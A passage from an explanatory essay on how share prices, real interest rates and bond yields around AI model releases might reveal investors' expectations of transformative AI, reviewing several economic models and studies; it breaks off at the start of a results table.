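In the column for γ = 2, shares would lose two thirds of their value on the day people learned that growth would be 10% a year instead of 2%, although no company had become less profitable. The interest rate would rise from 6% to 22%. Shareholders would then earn 22% a year, and after about eight years those who reinvested their dividends would be better off than if growth had stayed at 2%. Cochrane's *Stock Gyrations* (2018) used this reasoning to explain how good economic news could have contributed to a fall in US shares that February.

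Economists disagree about γ. Cochrane put it between about a half and 2, and thought a value above 1 was more likely in that case. Chow and colleagues cite a study of mortgage borrowers that implies a γ of about 10, which would make share prices fall steeply on news of faster growth. (They state the general condition backwards, but their conclusion from this example is right.) A γ of 10 is hard to believe in this simple model, because it implies a real interest rate of 22% when growth is 2%. In Chow and colleagues' own comparison of countries, real interest rates rose by only about half a percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. That implies a γ of about a half, at which faster growth raises share prices.

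More complicated models separate people's dislike of risk from their dislike of uneven consumption over time. Economists who build such models to explain share prices usually assume that people don't mind uneven consumption very much, so in their models faster growth raises share prices.

In *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, Gormsen and Lazarus (2026) provide some direct evidence on which effect is stronger. They divide changes in real interest rates into three parts, due to expected growth, risk and "pure discounting", which is roughly a change in impatience. Changes in pure discounting had a full effect on share valuations, while changes in expected growth had little effect or a negative one. An earlier draft, *Equity Duration and Interest Rates* (2025), compares the G7 countries, where real interest rates have all fallen since 1990. The size of the fall explains almost none of the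 difference in how their share valuations changed, but the pure-discounting part explains about 80% of it.

These results suggest that the effects of higher expected growth and the higher interest rates it brings have roughly cancelled out, as they would if γ were close to 1. If that also holds for transformative AI, we can infer almost nothing about how much growth investors expect from the price of the whole stock market relative to dividends. But expected growth in G7 countries since 1990 has never been anywhere near 10%, so the historical pattern might not hold.

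### Comparing AI shares with other shares

The formula assumes that all companies grow at the same rate, but a successful AI company could grow much faster than the rest. If its profit grows tenfold in ten years, the tenth year's profit is worth 5.1 times today's profit at a discount rate of 7%. A rate of 15% removes about half of that value, but still leaves 2.5 times today's profit.

The same is true of the whole company. The table shows the company's value as a multiple of today's profit, assuming it pays all its profit to shareholders.

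| | Discount rate 7% | Discount rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Profit never grows | 14 | 6.7 |
| Profit grows tenfold over ten years, then stays level | 100 | 33 |

Suppose investors value two companies at 14 times profit, then learn that AI will raise the discount rate to 15% and make one of the companies grow tenfold. That company's shares would more than double, and the other's would lose half their value. So transformative AI could easily raise the price of AI shares while lowering that of most others.

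A reader of the post by Chow and colleagues suggested comparing chip makers' shares with the wider market, because a higher discount rate lowers both. Chip makers suit this comparison because most large ones are listed, private competitors find them hard to displace, and they can sell to whichever developer wins. The comparison doesn't completely remove the effect of the discount rate, because fast-growing companies earn more of their profit in the distant future and so lose more value when the rate rises. In the table, raising the rate from 7% to 15% reduces the winner's value from seven times the other company's to five times, which is still a large gap.

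Comparing the two prices also helps when investors think extinction is possible. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that extinction would make all assets worthless, so the risk of it doesn't affect the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out at the same time. The two investors in the earlier example would both pay $95 for an AI share. If an ordinary share will be worth $100 as long as humanity survives, the investor who rules out extinction would pay $100 for it, slightly more than for the AI share. The investor who gives extinction a 60% chance would pay only $40, less than half the price of the AI share. The ratio therefore shows how likely each investor thinks a transformation is if humanity survives, but not how likely they think survival is.

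The reader added that Nvidia had risen by 161% in less than a year, about as much as Chow and colleagues hoped to earn over the long term by betting on higher interest rates. One share's gain in a good year is weak support for the method, which has two larger problems. First, high prices for chip shares may reflect only the boom in data centres, like the gains of Aschenbrenner's fund, and nobody knows what the shares would cost if investors had ruled out transformative AI. Second, some chip makers might lose from transformative AI. If AI could design chips as well as Nvidia's engineers, Nvidia would lose much of its advantage, while the companies that own chip factories would still have something scarce.

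### AI shares as insurance

Another reader argued that AI shares might be worth more to donors who want to influence how AI develops than to the average investor, even if everyone agreed on the forecast. The donors' money would be most useful if AI advanced quickly, which is also when AI shares would pay best, so they could reasonably pay more for the shares.

In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, applies similar reasoning to ordinary investors, arguing that people who fear losing their income to AI may buy AI shares as insurance. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though they expect to get back less than they pay, because it pays out when they most need the money. Similarly, a worker might accept a poor average return on AI shares because the shares would do well if AI took the worker's job.

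In Chen's model, each year carries a small chance of a sudden leap in AI that raises the economy's total consumption by half. Most of the gain goes to founders, early investors and the owners of companies that do not exist yet. Ordinary investors cannot buy those stakes. Their share of total consumption halves, so they consume three quarters as much as before (1.5 × 0.5).

Investors can buy shares in listed AI companies, which pay much higher dividends after the leap in AI, when investors value each extra dollar much more. These companies start with 15% of all dividends. After the leap, total dividends are 50% higher and AI companies pay 32% of them, so their dividends are 3.2 times the old level, while other companies' dividends are only 1.2 times the old level. Chen sets risk aversion (γ) at 4, so an extra dollar is worth 1/0.75⁴, or about 3.2 times as much, to somebody who has lost a quarter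 of their consumption.

If the chance of a leap is 1% a year, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. In the table below, the companies' dividends stay the same across rows, and only the leap's effect on investors changes. Chen reports the last row, and the other rows come from the same model.

| What the leap does to investors' consumption | AI shares | Other shares |
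|---|---|---|
| No leap is possible | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Raises it by half | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Lowers it by a quarter | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The chance of higher dividends explains only the rise from 9.5 to 11.8. The rest of the increase, from 11.8 to 26.5, is what investors pay for insurance. These investors think there is only about a 10% chance of a leap in the next ten years, but an analyst who treated the price as a forecast would conclude that they thought a leap was much more likely. If the leap made investors richer, AI shares would be slightly cheaper than if no leap were possible, even though the leap would still more than triple their dividends.

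A risk of extinction lowers the value of the insurance, because insurance pays nothing if everyone dies. If a fifth of the leaps killed everyone, AI shares would sell for 20.5 times dividends and other shares for 12.

It is hard to tell how much of the price of AI shares reflects their value as insurance. Chen notes that the Nasdaq Composite has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but accepts that this is a rough comparison. The Nasdaq includes many companies that have little to do with AI, the S&P 500 includes several AI companies, and some of the difference comes from faster profit growth. The result also depends on ordinary investors being unable to buy most of the AI industry. Anthropic's listing let them buy more of it, which in this model should lower what they pay for the insurance that other AI shares provide. Chip shares did fall that autumn, but there were many other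 reasons for the fall.

AI wrote the paper, apart from Chen's preface and most of one appendix. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked from his short outline, while other agents checked each draft against 25 tests. It took four rounds to remove invented data from the opening chart. Chen chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors himself. His preface also warns that one of the paper's propositions is wrong as written, but that proposition concerns whether people would try to block AI and does not affect the share prices. The paper's short formula for share prices is only approximate for AI shares, because it assumes that they sell for the same multiple of dividends before and after a leap. With a 1% chance of a leap, the formula gives a price of about 76 times dividends. Chen's figure of 26.5 comes from a fuller calculation that follows the companies through successive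 leaps.

### When AI makes shareholders richer

An AI boom might make shareholders rich. AI shares would then pay most when their owners needed the money least, which is the opposite of insurance. People would hold them only if they expected a high return, and a higher required return means a lower price today.

In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 11% a year, the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero, and the equity risk premium grows from 6% to more than 20%. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his summary. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the mechanism is that good news about AI can shift wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the households that determine the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.

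As a rough calculation, suppose the safe rate was 2% before the change. The gap between the discount rate and growth was then 2% + 6% − 2%, or 6%, so shares sold for about 17 times next year's dividends. Afterwards the gap is 0% + 20% − 11%, or 9%, and shares sell for about 11 times next year's dividends. Prices fall by a third even though dividends grow more than five times as fast. A smaller increase in the premium, such as the three percentage points that Wachter and Wachter estimate, would do less to lower prices.

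Chen and Maresca therefore disagree more about how transformative AI would affect shareholders than about AI itself. If it would make the typical shareholder poorer, AI shares act as insurance against that loss and should be expensive. They should be cheaper if it would make the typical shareholder richer, because they are then a risky bet on a boom.

The forecasts of Korinek and colleagues support the second possibility. In their extreme scenario, total US wages in 2030 are almost exactly what they would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. But the effect would differ greatly between people. A programmer who loses a $150,000 salary is worse off even if $50,000 of AI shares triple in value, whereas someone with $5 million of AI shares would hardly notice losing the same salary. A small part of the US population owns most of the country's shares and has the most influence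 on their prices. Those people would probably gain from an AI boom, unless private or future companies took most of the profits, as Chen assumes.

Past returns do not settle whether transformative AI would raise share prices. If investors wanted AI shares as insurance, they should have accepted low returns on them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) instead reports unusually high returns for the companies most exposed to AI. The researchers tracked AI use through records of 380 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, from a service that connects customers to more than 400 models. They measured each company's exposure by how strongly its share price moved with weekly growth in AI use between January 2024 and April 2026. The most exposed fifth of companies then returned about 0.6 percentage points a week more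 than the least exposed fifth.

That gap compounds to about 37% a year, far more than investors normally require for taking risk. Most of it probably came from unexpected good news, an explanation that Borri and colleagues also consider. Some of the response to that news could also be an insurance effect, because the price of insurance rises when the danger seems closer. The gap was larger around new releases from the leading developers, when the most exposed companies did 1.7% better over five days, but it was still about 0.34 points a week with those weeks excluded.

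If displacement by AI affected the returns that investors require, companies whose shares move with news about it might have earned different returns from other companies. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tests for this pattern using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks. It finds consistent evidence only for news about misinformation, and no reliable effect for socioeconomic harm, the category closest to what Chen describes.

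### How investors reacted to AI news in 2026

In early 2026, tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had improved quickly, and some investors began to worry that AI would work so well that customers would use it instead of software, accounting and legal companies. By late February, software shares were a third below their peak of the previous year, and IBM fell 13% on 23 February. But the S&P 500 was almost exactly where it had ended 2025, according to a report quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. Investors were moving money between industries more than out of shares.

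A scenario published by Citrini Research helped set off the falls. In it, AI agents raise output and profits through 2026 and the owners of computing power become very rich, but white-collar workers lose their jobs and have less to spend. These are roughly the winners and losers in Chen's model. The scenario put the Nasdaq Composite above 30,000 by October 2026, but the actual index peaked at about 27,600 that month.

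The Kent Clark Center asked a panel of finance experts whether a boom in services productivity over five years would substantially lower the valuations of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by their confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. Panelist Anil Kashyap thought large organizations could not change nearly as fast as they do in the Citrini scenario.

An exploratory study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), found a similar pattern around 24 February, when shares fell most in companies whose revenue AI most directly threatened. Around 5 March, when a report on the labour market came out, AI vendors' shares barely moved on average, while those of financial companies that used AI did worse. Investors seem to have considered how each company made its money instead of treating all AI news as good or bad.

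*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) recommended looking for a wide gap between the share prices of companies that AI would help and those it would replace, arguing that this gap should appear if investors expected AGI to go well. In 2023, prices looked normal. By 2026 the gap had widened, which is some evidence that investors were taking AI more seriously. It is weaker evidence that they expected AGI, because cheap AI programmers could ruin many software companies without changing the economy's growth rate.

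Investors had a mixed response to GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI began releasing on Thursday 3 September (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*). On Sunday Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared in a post that AGI had arrived. On Tuesday, the next trading day, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, rose 15%. Shares in the investment company SoftBank rose 2%, and Nvidia's fell 2%.

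Roytburg concludes that investors either did not believe Huang or had already priced AGI in. There are other possible explanations. Traders had been able to react to the model on Friday, so the main news over the weekend was Huang's opinion, and he has a financial interest in AI because his company sells the chips. He had also declared AGI in March, when Nvidia's shares fell by 0.3%.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought investors were responding to OpenAI's success in particular. Astra had put OpenAI ahead of its rivals for the first time in about a year, and the companies that rose were those most dependent on OpenAI. CoreWeave also had large debts, which had worried investors for months and magnified the effect of good news on its share price. Nvidia was already so large that traders often sold its shares to pay for others, Luria said. Nvidia had just reported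 quarterly revenue of $96 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and few people believed such growth could continue.

Nvidia's shares rose on 2 October after the company said its chips were running a version of Astra that produced text up to eight times as fast as the standard one, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Shares Rise After Saying Blackwell Chips Power OpenAI's New GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That was news about demand for Nvidia's products, which affects its profits whether or not anyone has built AGI. Halperin told Roytburg that shares were "a giant pain in the butt" to interpret because they reflect so many things. He would look instead at real interest rates, which should rise if investors expect much faster growth.

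## What the level of real interest rates says about expected growth

Halperin prefers real interest rates because an AI boom and an AI catastrophe should both push them up. People who expect to be much richer or dead in ten years have little or no reason to save for that time. When people save less, they lend less, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a 2023 post and concluded from the low rates at the time that investors thought transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within 30 to 50 years.

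A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. The most direct measure comes from inflation-linked bonds, which the US government sells as TIPS. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so someone who buys a 30-year TIPS at a yield of 2% gains 2% a year in buying power, whatever inflation turns out to be.

### Adding the risk of extinction

The formula r = ρ + γg, which links the interest rate to impatience (ρ), risk aversion (γ) and growth (g), leaves out the chance that nobody will be alive to collect the money. Call that chance x a year. Someone who lends $1 gets 1 + r dollars back a year later. As before, impatience and being richer by then take about ρ and γg off the value of those dollars. The risk of extinction takes off another x. They are willing to lend when

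(1 + r)(1 − ρ)(1 − γg)(1 − x) = 1

If ρ, γg and x are all small, this is very close to

r = ρ + γg + x

The table shows the real interest rate when ρ is 1%. The 30% row uses the growth rate that Chow and colleagues assume for an economy transformed by safe AI.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2%, no risk of extinction | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Growth of 10%, no risk of extinction | 6% | 11% | 21% |
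| Growth of 30%, no risk of extinction | 16% | 31% | 61% |
| Growth of 2%, 5% yearly risk of extinction | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The short formula gives too low a rate when the risks are large. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who sees even odds of extinction within a year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If that person borrows $10 at no interest, the loan costs them only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to repay it. They would want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reached 100%, twice the rate the formula gives.

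### How a small chance of AI affects a long bond

Few investors feel certain about AI, and a bond's price is an average over everything that might happen. At a real rate of 3%, a bond that pays $1 of today's buying power in 30 years sells for 41 cents. Suppose there is some chance that by then AI will have killed everyone, or made everyone so rich that another dollar hardly matters. The payment is worth almost nothing in either case, so investors pay only for the chance that neither happens.

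| Chance of transformative AI within 30 years | Price of the bond | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 cents | 3.0% |
| 10% | 37 cents | 3.4% |
| 25% | 31 cents | 4.0% |
| 50% | 21 cents | 5.4% |
| 90% | 4 cents | 11.2% |

A 50% chance halves the price but adds only 2.4 percentage points to the rate, because the loss is spread over 30 years. A 10% chance adds less than half a percentage point, which would be hard to notice among everything else that moves interest rates.

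Chow and colleagues used a fuller version of this model. They took the yearly probability of transformative AI arriving from a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. It starts at 2% and rises to 4%, which compounds to about a 63% chance over 30 years. They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if there were no chance of transformative AI. Less confident forecasts raised the rate much less, with a 20% chance by 2043 adding 1.1 percentage points and a 10% chance adding half a point.

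Raising the assumed probability that AI would be fatal from 0% to 100% raised the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. High rates could therefore indicate that investors expected AI to have an enormous effect, but not whether they expected that effect to be good.

The predicted rise in rates is much larger for people who think transformative AI is close. A 50% chance of it arriving by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 50% chance by 2027 would have added 13. In the inflation-linked bond data that Chow and colleagues examined, real rates had never gone above 5%.

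### Whether rates have followed growth

Testing the theory requires a good measure of real rates, but most bonds are not linked to inflation. Researchers usually take an ordinary bond's yield and subtract an estimate of expected inflation, often based on past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have put expected US inflation at 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The two estimates of the real rate would have differed by one percentage point.

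Chow and colleagues avoided this problem in their post by using inflation-linked bonds from the United States since 1999, Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991 and Australia since 1995. When real rates were higher, economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years tended to be faster. They found a similar pattern in 39 countries since 1954 using interest rates and growth that were not adjusted for inflation. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of data points, because the growth periods overlap. For example, the ten years from 2000 and the ten years from 2001 share nine years, so the US data contained only about two separate decades.

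In a longer paper from November 2023, Chow and colleagues added better evidence. They used surveys by Consensus Economics, which asks professional forecasters in 89 countries about growth and inflation over the next ten years. They compared the growth forecasts with real interest rates, which they measured using inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries and ordinary bonds after subtracting the forecasters' expected inflation. They also subtracted an estimate of the risk that a government would not repay. Real rates rose by an average of 0.53 percentage points for each extra point of expected growth, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 depending on the bonds and the period.

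The link was statistically clear, but changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. The comparison also could not show that higher expected growth caused higher rates. The economists planned to test this using announcements of new patents, which raise growth forecasts for reasons unrelated to interest rates, but had not finished the test as of November 2023.

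Their claims have changed since the first post, which said that growth and extinction risk would raise real rates "under every mainstream economic model". The November paper listed exceptions, such as models in which people care only about their consumption relative to others'. By December 2024 the paper's title referred to real interest rates instead of asset pricing, and its abstract, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), stated that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates. Andrews and Farboodi, who cite a version from June 2026, describe the finding more cautiously as a positive correlation. They also cite that version for the point that AI could lower real rates by making people less sure of their future income.

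If the average of 0.53 held for much faster growth, expecting growth of 10% a year instead of 2% would add about 4 percentage points to real rates, and expecting 5% would add 1.6. China and the East Asian "tigers" grew at about 10% for long periods, and Chow and colleagues wanted to test the relationship there, but real rates are difficult to measure for those economies.

### Real rates in 2026

The 30-year TIPS yield rose from −0.4% to 1.6% during 2022. On 31 March 2026 it was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years, according to Halperin on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Ordinary ten-year bonds yielded about 5% in early December, so if investors expected inflation of 2% to 3% a year, the ten-year real rate was also about 2% to 3%.

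Halperin thought these rates were far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations of people in San Francisco. He said that growth of 10% or more would "certainly push up interest rates a lot", and 30% even more so. But he thought it would be hard to detect an expectation of 5% growth, though that would be astounding by historical standards. Growth of 5% might add 1.6 points to real rates, which is less than they rose in 2022 alone. Halperin thinks AI could speed up growth dramatically in the long run, but he infers from the market that investors doubt this will happen in the next five or ten years, and perhaps the next twenty.

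The March rate was almost exactly what the model of Chow and colleagues gives when transformative AI has no chance of arriving. This match is a coincidence and should not be read as the market's forecast, because the model's rate was already 1.2 points too high at the end of 2022. An analyst could instead assume a 30-year rate without AI and attribute the rest of the March rate to transformative AI. If the rate without AI were 1.6%, as at the end of 2022, the remaining 1.15 points would imply about a 29% chance of transformative AI within 30 years. Assuming 2% would lower that chance to 20%, and assuming 2.5% would lower it to 7%.

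The level of real rates is weak evidence about whether investors see a moderate probability of transformative AI, because nobody can observe what the rate would be without AI. It is better evidence about very confident forecasts. For investors to have given transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, the 30-year real rate without AI would have to be almost -4%.

### Why rates have risen

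The timing suggests AI was not the main cause. About two thirds of the rise in the 30-year rate since the start of 2022 came in that year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November. Inflation was high, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero to above 4%. Chow and colleagues considered these much more plausible causes than AI, and in 2026 Halperin still attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy.

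In most models, monetary policy should hardly affect a 30-year real rate, because central banks control short-term rates and investors expect policy to return to normal. *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* (Nagel, 2026) offers an explanation for how policy could have such a lasting effect. In its model, people form their expectations from the inflation they have lived through and do not foresee that inflation and real rates will fall back. Long-term real rates then move about as much as short-term ones.

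Government borrowing probably matters too. Consensus Economics attributes high bond yields in Europe partly to the expected cost of pensions, health care and rearmament. It linked Britain's real yields, the highest among the countries it compared, to doubts about inflation and public debt. An expected AI boom could raise rates everywhere, but it would not easily explain why Britain's were the highest.

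AI companies also borrow. Halperin mentioned a bond of about $27 billion from Meta and thought that demand for money to build data centres was probably already raising rates. But the US government's deficit in its 2025 financial year was about $1.8 trillion, roughly six times the value of the AI-related bonds that the Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to issue in 2026. This comparison somewhat understates AI's effect, because these companies also spend profits that shareholders might otherwise have saved. Borrowing to build data centres can raise interest rates even if nobody expects growth above 3%.

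Some analysts see a more lasting change. An analyst quoted in Axios' *The bond market's new bet on interest rates* (2026) expected higher productivity to keep real rates high by giving businesses more to invest in. Haver Analytics' *The Real Rate Has Turned* (2026) reports that both professional forecasters and a Federal Reserve model expected real rates to stay up. But Rachel (2025) estimated that the natural real rate, where an economy would settle without pressure from inflation or recession, was only about 0% to 1.2% and would drift down unless something like AI or deglobalization raised it. In a February 2026 poll cited in Robeco's *Divergent*, nearly 60% of economists thought AI's effect on that rate would be negligible.

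Monetary policy and government borrowing could plausibly explain the whole rise in real interest rates. AI investment has probably contributed, and there is no sign in these figures that an expectation of explosive growth is also needed to explain the rise.

### Saving for an uncertain future

The simple formula assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. If they don't, they may save more in case things go badly. When growth varies around its average in the usual bell-shaped way, the formula becomes

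r = ρ + γg + x − ½γ²v

where v is the variance of growth, a measure of how widely it could differ from the average. Suppose γ is 2 and AI raises expected growth from 2% to 4%, which adds 4 points to the rate. If AI also raises the standard deviation of yearly growth, the square root of the variance, from 2% to 14%, extra caution removes almost all of that increase. A standard deviation of 14% would be extraordinary for a whole country, but it is easy to imagine for a worker whose job AI might replace.

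Chow and colleagues tested a version of this objection by adding a chance that the economy would stop growing. With a 20% chance of stagnation by 2053, Cotra's forecast still raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 points, compared with about 3 without that chance. The outcome in Chen's model is worse than stagnation, because a leap in AI makes ordinary investors so much poorer that an extra dollar is worth 3.2 times as much to them. If those investors see a 10% chance of this within ten years, a bond that pays out then becomes about 22% more valuable, and its annual yield falls by about 2 points. A 10% chance that a dollar would become worthless would instead raise the yield by about 1 point.

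Chow and colleagues argue that even if only a small elite gains from AI, the elite's reduced wish to save will have the most influence on interest rates because it owns most of the wealth. That seems right if the rich hold the bonds and spend more as they get richer. But the conclusion isn't guaranteed, since the safe interest rate falls almost to zero in Maresca's 2026 model. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, the effect on bond yields was small and negative at every maturity, even when companies adopted AI very quickly. PIMCO, a large manager of bond funds, also thinks AI may lower real rates in the medium term by making people save more and improving governments' finances.

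### New things to buy

Nicholas Decker, an economics writer quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that growth brings better goods, not just more of the same ones. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If a dollar will buy better things in the future, people might want to save more, and interest rates could fall.

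Suppose AI triples everyone's income. With γ at 1, an extra dollar would normally be worth a third as much to them as it is now. But if that dollar could also buy a treatment that slows ageing, which no amount of money can buy today, it might be worth as much as before. Someone who expected the treatment to be available in 2045 would have a strong reason to save for it.

Chow and colleagues accept that safe transformative AI might leave real rates unchanged. They cite work by Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. The risk of extinction would still raise rates. Past growth also brought many new goods, including cars, antibiotics and computers, and rates still tended to rise with expected growth. New goods may be one reason rates rose by only about half a percentage point for each point of growth. To remove the effect altogether,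 AI would have to change what people can buy even more than earlier inventions did.

### Borrowing before a catastrophe

Hardly anyone who fears extinction from AI seems to have taken out a large loan and spent it. Many people who think catastrophe is likely still plan for a future without one, since their plans matter only in that case. They may also doubt that a bank would lend them much.

The theory only requires people to save a little less, not to go on a spending spree, and there is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. In another study there, people who learned that they would probably live longer than they had thought invested more in crops and livestock. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually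 kills by about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

These studies concern illnesses that people had seen kill others. Extinction from AI is much more abstract, and Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how extinction risk affects interest rates. The effect would also be small if extinction is as likely as most researchers estimate. If investors saw a 10% chance of extinction over 30 years and behaved exactly as the theory predicts, the 30-year rate would rise by about a third of a percentage point.

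### Whether anyone trades on a 30-year forecast

Pension funds and insurers buy 30-year bonds because they have promised to make payments in the 2050s, and most traders sell long before a bond matures, so many buyers are not forecasting growth that far ahead. The obstacles that can keep AI shares mispriced also apply to long bonds, so the price of a long bond may reflect little thought about AI.

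Chow and colleagues reply that market prices have sometimes reflected information before officials disclosed it. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices seemed to point to the company responsible before any official finding. The economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers rose by 461% after the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the government had not said that the bombs used lithium. A trader also doesn't need to wait 30 years to profit from a long-term forecast, because the bond's price will change when others come to share that forecast.

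Both examples involve facts that somebody already knew and that affected particular companies, which is different from predicting a technology that does not exist yet. The link between real rates and growth over the following 10 to 20 years is more relevant evidence, but it comes from decades in which growth changed fairly little. Chow and colleagues themselves called for more research on how well markets forecast distant events.

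### A race for wealth before AI arrives

Interest rates might also rise because people want to be as rich as possible when AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI will take over workers' jobs, and the income from that work will go to households in proportion to the wealth they own at the time. Every household then has a reason to save more than its neighbours. If they all do so, nobody's share grows, but any household that stopped would end up with a smaller share.

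In this model, more saving lowers what machines and buildings earn, because there are more of them, but it doesn't lower interest rates on loans as it usually would. Suppose a dollar of capital earns 3% a year, and there is a 5% chance that AI arrives within the year. If it does, each dollar of capital also gives its owner a claim on AI income worth $2. A 5% chance of $2 is worth 10 cents, so the expected return on capital is 13%. A lender gives up that claim, and will want about 13% interest to make up for it.

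In Maresca's main scenarios, the one-year interest rate rises to between 10% and 16% before AI has changed the economy, compared with about 3% without the race. US rates in 2026 were far below that, so either households did not expect transformative AI soon or they did not expect wealth to decide who would benefit from it. The second possibility is quite likely even among people who expect transformative AI soon. Governments might tax AI income and share it out, or most of it might go to a few founders, in which case owning a little more capital would hardly help.

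Maresca's 2025 and 2026 models both assume that AI will automate most work, yet one predicts very high interest rates and the other predicts rates near zero. Economists therefore can't infer from low rates that investors expect slow growth unless they know who will receive the income from AI and who buys bonds.

### If the market is wrong

Chow and colleagues argue that if investors are right, transformative AI is probably not near, and people who expect it within ten years should reconsider. If investors are wrong, they argue, long-term bonds are too expensive, and anyone who recognizes this can profit by betting that real rates will rise.

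They estimated how much money was at stake if rates were 3 percentage points too low. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, which would lose roughly 12% of their value, or $2 trillion, if rates rose by that much. A little over half of that loss would come from bonds with more than ten years to run. Very long bonds would lose a much larger share of their value. A 20-year inflation-linked bond that pays everything at the end would lose about 44% if its yield rose from 1.6% to 4.6%.

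Some people made this bet, including Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote publicly that he had bet against 30-year government bonds. Real rates then rose, and a 20-year bond of this kind would lose about a fifth of its value if its yield went from 1.6% to 2.75%. A gain from that rise would be little evidence about AI, because monetary policy and government borrowing could have caused all of it. The bet could also fail even if transformative AI arrives, because long-term rates might not rise if Decker or Maresca's later model is right.

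A bet against bonds pays nothing if AI kills everyone before other investors change their minds. For people who fear this, Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing money and spending it now, for example on AI safety research. The debt would be easy to repay if AI made the borrower rich, and would not have to be repaid if AI killed everyone. Few people can borrow as cheaply as the US government, but even at the government's rate of 2.75%, each dollar borrowed for 30 years would become a debt of about $2.26 in today's money. Someone who was wrong about AI would have to repay that out of an ordinary income.

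## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

Economists can't observe what real interest rates would be without AI, but they can measure how rates change when investors learn something new about it. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Yields fell, by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. Yields should rise if impressive models make investors expect faster growth.

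Bond prices rise when yields fall. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $61.39 at a yield of 5% and $61.98 at 4.9%, a gain of about 1%. A 30-year bond of the same kind would gain nearly 3%. So investors were paying more for safe payments in the distant future at the time AI companies were releasing new models.

Andrews and Farboodi measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and then again with 30 days on each side. They started before the release because outsiders often see a model early. For example, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

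AI companies release models so often that these windows overlap. For example, 25 February 2025 came eight days after xAI released Grok 3, one day after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two days before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The researchers therefore used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. It assumes that every release has the same effect a given number of days from its release date, so a minor update is assumed to move yields as much the day after its release as GPT-4 did.

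### Could the falls be luck?

Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so 30 dates chosen at random might also show a fall. To find out how often, Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. This gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a change at least this extreme if releases had no effect. If 2% of the random sets show a fall at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.04, because the test doubles the figure to allow for rises as well as falls.

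This test treats the timing of releases within a year as random, which may be wrong if AI companies respond to each other. Google and OpenAI released models on successive days in January 2025, and xAI and Google did so that November. A second test, the time-shift test, keeps the real spacing between releases but shifts the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If yields fell just as much with a shift of, say, 80 days, then the fall around the real dates is not unusual. The time-shift test assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs spare data at the end of the period, so it could use only 22 of the 30 dates.

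The researchers tested ordinary bonds and TIPS at several maturities. Someone who runs a dozen tests has a good chance of finding an effect by chance alone, so the p-values below include a correction for multiple tests. The researchers also divided the releases by whether forecasters then expected AGI earlier or later, and the results below include this split.

| | Permutation, 15 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
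|---|---|---|---|---|
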